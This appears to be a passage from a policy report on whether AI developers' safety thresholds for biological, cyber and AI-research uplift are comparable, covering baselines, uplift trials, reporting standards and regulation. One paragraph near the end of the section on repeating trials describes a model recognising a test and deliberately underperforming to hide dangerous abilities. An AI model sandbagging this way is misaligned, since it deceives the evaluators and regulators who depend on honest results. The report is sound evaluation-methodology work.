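Anterola and colleagues would count only uplift concentrated in stages limited by materials or hands-on skill. They argue that better information alone leaves the overall chance of success unchanged, but that doesn't follow from their formula. The formula multiplies the chances of success at each stage, so doubling the chance at one stage doubles the overall chance. Suppose the chance is 50% at a stage that depends on information and 1% at a stage that depends on skill, which makes the overall chance 0.5%. If a model raises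 the 50% to 100%, the overall chance doubles to 1% but rises by only half a percentage point. Whether better information counts as important uplift therefore depends on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points, and the proposed floor uses a ratio.

### Two thresholds for AI research that almost match

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues claim a closer match. Anthropic's threshold involves doubling the rate of AI progress, which it explains as two years' progress in one. OpenAI's Critical threshold involves progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. If normal progress in a year is *r*, the extra progress is:

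doubling for a year: (2 − 1) × *r* = *r*

five times the normal rate for *m* months: (5 − 1) × *r* × *m*/12 = *r* × *m*/3

The two thresholds represent equal extra progress when *m* is 3, so Anterola and colleagues call them equivalent if "several months" means three, and propose a common threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months.

But a model can meet one threshold and not the other, even if both require the same amount of extra progress. If progress ran at three times the normal rate for a whole year, it would exceed Anthropic's doubling but never reach OpenAI's fivefold rate. Three months at five times the normal rate and nine months at the normal rate add up to exactly two years' progress in one year. On this reading, crossing OpenAI's threshold implies meeting Anthropic's numerical condition, provided that progress doesn't fall below normal in the remaining months.

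Using scores read from a chart, they estimate that Anthropic's models improved at about 2.7 times the earlier rate over the 134 days before Mythos Preview's release. That is well below the proposed common threshold, but it would exceed a doubling if it continued for a year.

The comparison assumes that progress in 2024 was as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024, the period used in Anthropic's earlier policy. It also leaves out Anthropic's second condition, that automation of research is a plausible cause of the doubling. A company that doubled its progress by buying more computing power would meet the numerical condition without crossing the threshold.

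### Do developers already agree on uplift to non-experts?

Industry reports suggest that such differences are minor. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes its members' thresholds as slight variations on one core question, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports a similar consensus about non-experts and cyberattacks, and agreement that fully automated attacks are a concern.

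This agreement helps evaluators decide whom to recruit and what to test first, but it doesn't settle what result would count as crossing a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the meaning of "significant" to each developer's judgement and calls the choice of baseline an open question.

The thresholds it collected in May 2025 also differ from one another, even within the consensus. Anthropic and OpenAI used different baseline years, and Anthropic assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to work, while OpenAI did not specify a time limit. Microsoft rated meaningful uplift to someone with a scientific or technical education as High and reserved Critical for help to less skilled people or for especially dangerous new threats. OpenAI's single definition of a novice could cover people in both of Microsoft's groups.

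*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* pointed out in December 2025 that Amazon required "material" uplift without stating an amount. Gupta and colleagues later set an amount for Amazon's own study. Another developer could test the same model using a different amount and reach a different verdict, while still applying the consensus threshold faithfully.

Cyberattack thresholds even differ in the attackers they consider. In the Frontier Model Forum's list, Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations. One of Meta's describes an automated attack on a well-protected company and doesn't specify an attacker's skill. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that evaluators who don't consider expert attackers may underestimate the risk.

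The verdicts will still agree for models that help very little or a great deal. In the invented example, they agree when novices succeed less than 20% of the time or at least 50% of the time. They differ between those figures, even though both thresholds are about non-experts.

### Precautionary designations

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards without first establishing that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections without determining whether the model required them. Its policy calls for stronger protections when it can't establish that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The choice of baseline might seem irrelevant if developers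 add safeguards whenever they are unsure.

But precaution changes only who benefits from doubt, and the developer still has to rule out uplift over some baseline. Suppose that trials of the invented model put novices' success rate somewhere between 22% and 38%, that the baseline rates are certain, and that the bar is a doubling:

| Baseline | Possible ratio | If safeguards require proof | If safeguards apply in cases of doubt |
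|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2.2 to 3.8 | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |
| Today's internet | 1.2 to 2.1 | No safeguards | Add safeguards |
| Previous model | 0.9 to 1.5 | No safeguards | No safeguards |

Precaution changes the conclusion only when the baseline is today's internet. A developer that uses its previous model as the baseline can still rule out a doubling and release the new model without stronger safeguards.

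The choice of baseline could matter for a model like Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested alongside Opus 4 and judged not to need ASL-3 protections. Sonnet 4's ratio in the planning trial was 1.70, well below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk, but it would have reached 2.8 if the control group had scored 15% instead of 25%. Anthropic said it measured success against the tools available in 2023, but the control group used basic internet resources at the time of the trial, and nobody measured how people with the older tools would have done. A different ratio might not have changed the decision, because Anthropic also had other evidence, including expert testing in which Sonnet 4 performed clearly below Opus 4.

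The baseline also matters after a developer has made a precautionary designation. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 protections at extended help with weapons that adds to what people can do without large language models. That is a pre-AI baseline, whereas the online resources of 2023 could include ChatGPT. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Reaching that conclusion would require comparing the model's help with some baseline.

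Developers do not all reach the same precautionary verdict. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 as below the company's threshold for CBRN uplift. Because the developers assessed different models, this result doesn't prove that Google DeepMind's threshold was harder to cross than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. For the same reason, the designations of Opus 4 and GPT-5 don't show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are equivalent.

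The baseline matters less for a company that, as a precaution, treats every new flagship model as past its lower biology threshold, because it will add the same safeguards whichever baseline it uses. It still needs a comparison to rule out the lower threshold for smaller models, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4, and to decide whether a flagship has reached a higher threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026 but presented its tests as ruling out Critical, which has no stated baseline for biology.

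## Why outsiders struggle to check whether thresholds are equivalent

Suppose an evaluator outside the industry wants to know whether two developers' biology thresholds are equivalent. One developer promises stronger safeguards for a model that doubles novices' success rate compared with the tools of 2021, and the other for a model that raises it by a fifth compared with existing models. If novices succeed 10% of the time with the tools of 2021 and 25% with existing models, the thresholds are success rates of 20% and 30%. If they succeed 15% and 25% of the time, both thresholds are 30%. The evaluator can't tell from the wording which case applies without knowing both baseline success rates, measured for the same kind of people on the same task.

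### What the evaluator needs

Developers hold most of the information that would let an outsider compare thresholds and check how companies apply them. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how much harm publishing this information could do.

| Information | What it would settle | Risk in publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| The control group's tools and their date | Whether the baseline is pre-AI or post-AI | Very low |
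| Participants' training and practice with AI | Whether "novice" means the same people in both trials | Very low |
| Tasks and grading rules | Whether the scores measure the same ability | High if they describe steps of an attack |
| Raw scores, group sizes and uncertainty | What success rate each threshold requires | Low for totals, higher for individual steps |
| The gain that counts, and when the developer chose it | Where the threshold lies, and whether it moved after the results came in | Low |
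| Access to the model without its safeguards | Whether the developer judged its own model correctly | High, so only for vetted testers |

The evaluator also needs to know which attackers the developer is worried about. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, uplift is poorly defined in general and becomes clearer once a study describes the attacker's motives and resources.

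### Thresholds without a stated amount

Most frameworks don't specify how much uplift would meet a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, much as Amazon's framework leaves "material" uplift undefined.

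These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a vague framework may apply a strict limit internally. Reluctance to disclose may also not fully explain the low scores. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the part that includes thresholds, possibly because nobody has yet worked out good methods for it.

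Companies also say little about how they chose their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found no such explanation in the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It shared its list of specific CBRN capabilities that would require stronger safeguards only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Meta withheld the details of how its threat scenarios could unfold. A university evaluator could therefore read Anthropic's and Meta's thresholds without learning which capabilities would trigger them.

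### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a standard for what developers publish about their tests. Its three lead authors each wrote a draft, building on an earlier checklist by one of the paper's authors, and then combined the drafts. They revised the combined draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two published reports, which helped the authors find criteria that readers interpreted differently.

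The standard's 28 criteria cover the threat that a test relates to, its construction and grading, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the model's results, the baseline, and the interpretation. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Under the standard, a report without full marks on all 28 doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests. The information must appear in the developer's own report, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in a benchmark's original paper.

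Some criteria address the risk that developers will change their thresholds after seeing test results. Developers should state which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, whether they chose those scores before the test, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full marks, they must also disclose whether they registered this information in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

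The 28 criteria apply to benchmarks and don't cover everything that matters in an uplift trial. For trials, the authors interviewed people who had run them and wrote provisional advice. It recommends that developers report:

- how they designed the task and whether they consulted specialists
- how they defined and recruited participants, including their education and experience with AI
- what size of effect the trial could detect
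- what they did to stop participants breaking the rules, and any notable breaches
- which models participants used, with what safeguards, tools and training

A developer that followed this advice would give the evaluator much of what they need, but the advice has no scoring system, so nobody can yet use it to grade a trial. Even a perfect score would not mean the test was good, because the standard covers only how well a developer describes the test.

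### How developers' reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers resolved their disagreements in meetings and invited the companies to comment. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight and partly met another eight. No report met the other seven.

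Results for individual tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. The best result for any test in Anthropic's report was 11 of 23, and in Google's it was 5 of 19. None of the reports specified results that would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic published a level of concern for each benchmark, but didn't explain how it would combine results across benchmarks into a verdict.

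Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of other Gemini models. When researchers added published scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and the differences on the other three could be due to chance. This comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

A test's format can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that used o1 as its baseline would have found no improvement with the first version and a gain of nine percentage points with the second.

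The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* listed no published biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1. The November edition noted that Anthropic had not evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risks. Without a result for that model, outsiders could not compare how Anthropic and another company applied their chemical thresholds.

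Even an outsider who knows every score can't infer a developer's threshold unless the developer explains how it got from the scores to its verdict. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an online critique of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies usually don't explain why strong results still indicate safety.

Anthropic used very different reference points in its reports on two models from the second half of 2026. For Claude Opus 5 in July, it compared the model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test with that of expert virologists. For Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it reported graders' estimates of how long experts' work would have taken without the model. Neither comparison involves a control group, and one can't be converted into the other. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September without describing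 what attackers could do unaided, which gave outsiders even less to compare.

### Repeating a developer's trial

An evaluator who can't learn enough from a report could try to repeat the trial. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that even in fields as established as the social and behavioural sciences, only about half of published claims hold up when researchers test them with new data.

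The test material is often secret. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether these required planning or recall of facts. A sample question with the dangerous parts removed, like the one OpenAI published with its 2024 trial, would show readers roughly how hard the questions are, but it would not be enough for them to repeat the test.

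An outside evaluator could write a substitute task, but a different result might reflect the task rather than the model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to choose substitutes. Researchers would describe tasks along a common set of dimensions, then check whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. As an example of a minimum standard, they suggest that the predictions should explain at least a quarter of the variation in new data. That could leave up to three-quarters unexplained, which is a weak basis for declaring two thresholds equivalent.

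Small samples make even the meaning of a numerical threshold uncertain. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the true unaided success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%, so a promise to act when a model doubles success could mean acting at anything from 6% to 30%. The baselines in Anthropic's planning trials, which had groups of 8 to 10, were even less precise.

Comparing two trials requires even more people, because each uplift estimate has its own error. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, one trial needs about 16 people per group, or 32 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 20 points. To have the same chance of detecting a 20-point gap between the uplifts in two trials, researchers would need about 32 people in each of the four groups, or 128 in total.

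Outsiders may be unable to identify or access the model that was tested. RAND did not name the models in its 2024 attack-planning study, so readers cannot confirm Gupta and colleagues' description of it as a test of GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues do not name the model in their own trial either. The experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial used a special version of GPT-4. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial, and notes that repeating work on closed models depends on records such as prompts and logs. These records help outsiders check the analysis, but outsiders cannot repeat the trial with new participants once the model has been withdrawn.

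Outside testers with only a customer's access measure the combined effect of the model and its safeguards. But removing the safeguards can also affect the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that one OpenAI model did better on two biological and chemical tests with its safety measures than without them, possibly because retraining a model to stop refusing also makes it less capable. Evaluators therefore need to know how the developer removed the safeguards, and ideally need access to both versions. It is even harder for them to recreate the internet that the control group used, because AI answers and AI-written pages have changed search results.

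Human trials are also slow and expensive. Full attendance at the trial by Hong and colleagues would have taken almost 24,000 hours in total. At an assumed rate of $25 an hour, that would cost about $600,000 before laboratories, materials or staff. For comparison, the online post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* puts the cost of 50 one-hour coding tasks at about $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times as much for tasks that require experts. That plan is cheaper partly because it relies on estimates of how long people would take without AI instead of paying a control group.

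An outside trial of one model could easily finish after its developer has replaced it. Hong and colleagues published their results the year after their sessions ended, and Anthropic released at least three models in the second half of 2026.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a model could deliberately underperform to conceal dangerous abilities. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model might learn such behaviour without its developer knowing.

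If a model deliberately underperformed in a trial, the people using it would score lower while the control group's scores stayed the same, so uplift would look too small. If the baseline were an earlier model, uplift could look too small or too large, because the earlier model might have underperformed even more.

### What public institutes and outside testers can check

Some developers share more with national AI safety institutes than with the public. In December 2024, for example, the US standards agency NIST published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 conducted before the model's release. Institutes with such access can run the same test on several companies' models under the same conditions, which removes many of the differences between developers' own reports. They can also confirm details that a developer keeps secret, though they sometimes have very little time to test a model before its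 release.

An institute that tests models from different developers can make a limited check on whether their thresholds are equivalent. If it found two models equally capable, but only one developer had added safeguards, the companies' thresholds or their ways of applying them would have to differ. The institute could not tell which without knowing how each company had reached its decision.

The institute would need a human trial to measure how much either model helps people, because benchmarks alone can't show this. But official guidance does not fully specify the baseline for such a trial. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, describes uplift studies as comparing AI with a "status quo" such as the internet. In 2026 the status quo for most people includes chatbots and AI answers in search results. Two institutes could therefore both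 follow that definition even if only one of them let its control group use AI.

### What SB 53 and the EU Code require

California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

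Besides holding large developers to their own frameworks, the law requires all of them to publish summaries of their risk assessments with new models, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 includes its own baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information a model provides if the public can already get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). A company could use this exclusion for facts that its model repeats from a textbook, but not for facts available only from a rival's chatbot. The comparison resembles a pre-AI baseline without a date, but it covers information rather than the success rates that an uplift trial measures.

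The claim is largely correct for the thresholds themselves. The law doesn't specify how much uplift should trigger safeguards or require companies to use the same control group. One company could compare its new model with the tools of 2021 and another with its own previous model, and both could comply. The fines may even lead cautious lawyers to prefer vague thresholds, because a prosecutor could more easily prove that a company broke a promise to act on a gain of 20 percentage points than a promise to act on "material" uplift.

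Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires companies that sign to set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, explain why these keep the model safe, and leave a margin for uncertainty, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Companies must also supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office, which can then see documents that the public may see only in summary.

A threshold can be measurable without including a baseline. In its 2025 framework, xAI aimed for its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That figure measures how often the model answers, but an answer may help someone a great deal or not at all.

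### Reporting against two baselines

A developer could report novices' success rates with pre-AI tools, the best existing models and the new model. In the opening example, this would show whether novices using 2021 tools succeeded 10% or 15% of the time, and therefore whether the two thresholds matched. It would also guard against risk creep, the unnoticed build-up of small increases in risk.

Measuring a pre-AI success rate requires an extra control group, and two companies' rates would be comparable only if their tasks were. If one company reported a rate of 10% and another reported 15%, the second might have set an easier task.

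### Sharing control groups

If several developers used the same tasks and graders, they could pool their control participants and measure uplift from the same baseline. Standard task libraries and versioned testing infrastructure would make pooling easier. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, the RAND edition of their interviews with practitioners, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) list both among the solutions now emerging.

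Pooling control groups would improve precision only modestly. Suppose four developers each test 10 people with a model and 10 without. Pooling all 40 control participants would reduce the standard error of each developer's uplift estimate by about 21%. Even an unlimited control group would reduce it by only 29%, because each developer would still have just 10 people using its model. The main benefit of pooling is that differences between control groups could no longer explain differences between the developers' results.

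A flaw in a shared control group would also distort every company's results. For example, if the group's members were unusually weak or poorly motivated, every company's uplift would look too large. The data would become outdated as search tools and people's skills changed, so someone would have to repeat the control condition regularly.

### Trials run by public institutes

Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to store trial plans in restricted repositories and have independent experts review the methods before anyone collects data. This would prevent a developer from quietly changing the standard after seeing the results, while keeping dangerous protocols confidential. Institutes could also run the trials themselves, with one control group and a separate group for each company's model.

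Such trials would depend on companies supplying models without safeguards, possibly for testing alongside their competitors' models. They would also take months, so they could not inform every release. But an institute can check whether two written thresholds match without access to an unreleased model. It could measure how novices perform on a standard task with archived tools, with today's internet and with the best models already available. Anyone could then calculate the success rate that each threshold requires. An institute might repeat this once a year, at public expense, and leave developers to test their own models against the results.

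The calculation works only if developers state a number, because a control group of any size can't show what success rate counts as "meaningful" or "material" uplift. Stating a number takes almost no effort, but it makes a company's later decisions easier to challenge.

### The security objection

Developers have a good reason not to publish everything. A complete task and grading guide could serve as instructions, and success rates for individual steps would reveal where novices usually fail and where a model helps them most. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give such details to an independent party, such as an AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. The public would then have to trust that party's judgement and could not use the withheld details to compare companies.

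The objection to publishing is much weaker for the date a control group was tested, the tools it could use, the participants' backgrounds, the total scores and how large a gain must be to count. In 2024, OpenAI published the sizes of its groups, the participants' qualifications, the AI tools it had banned and the average scores, but withheld the sensitive parts of its tasks.
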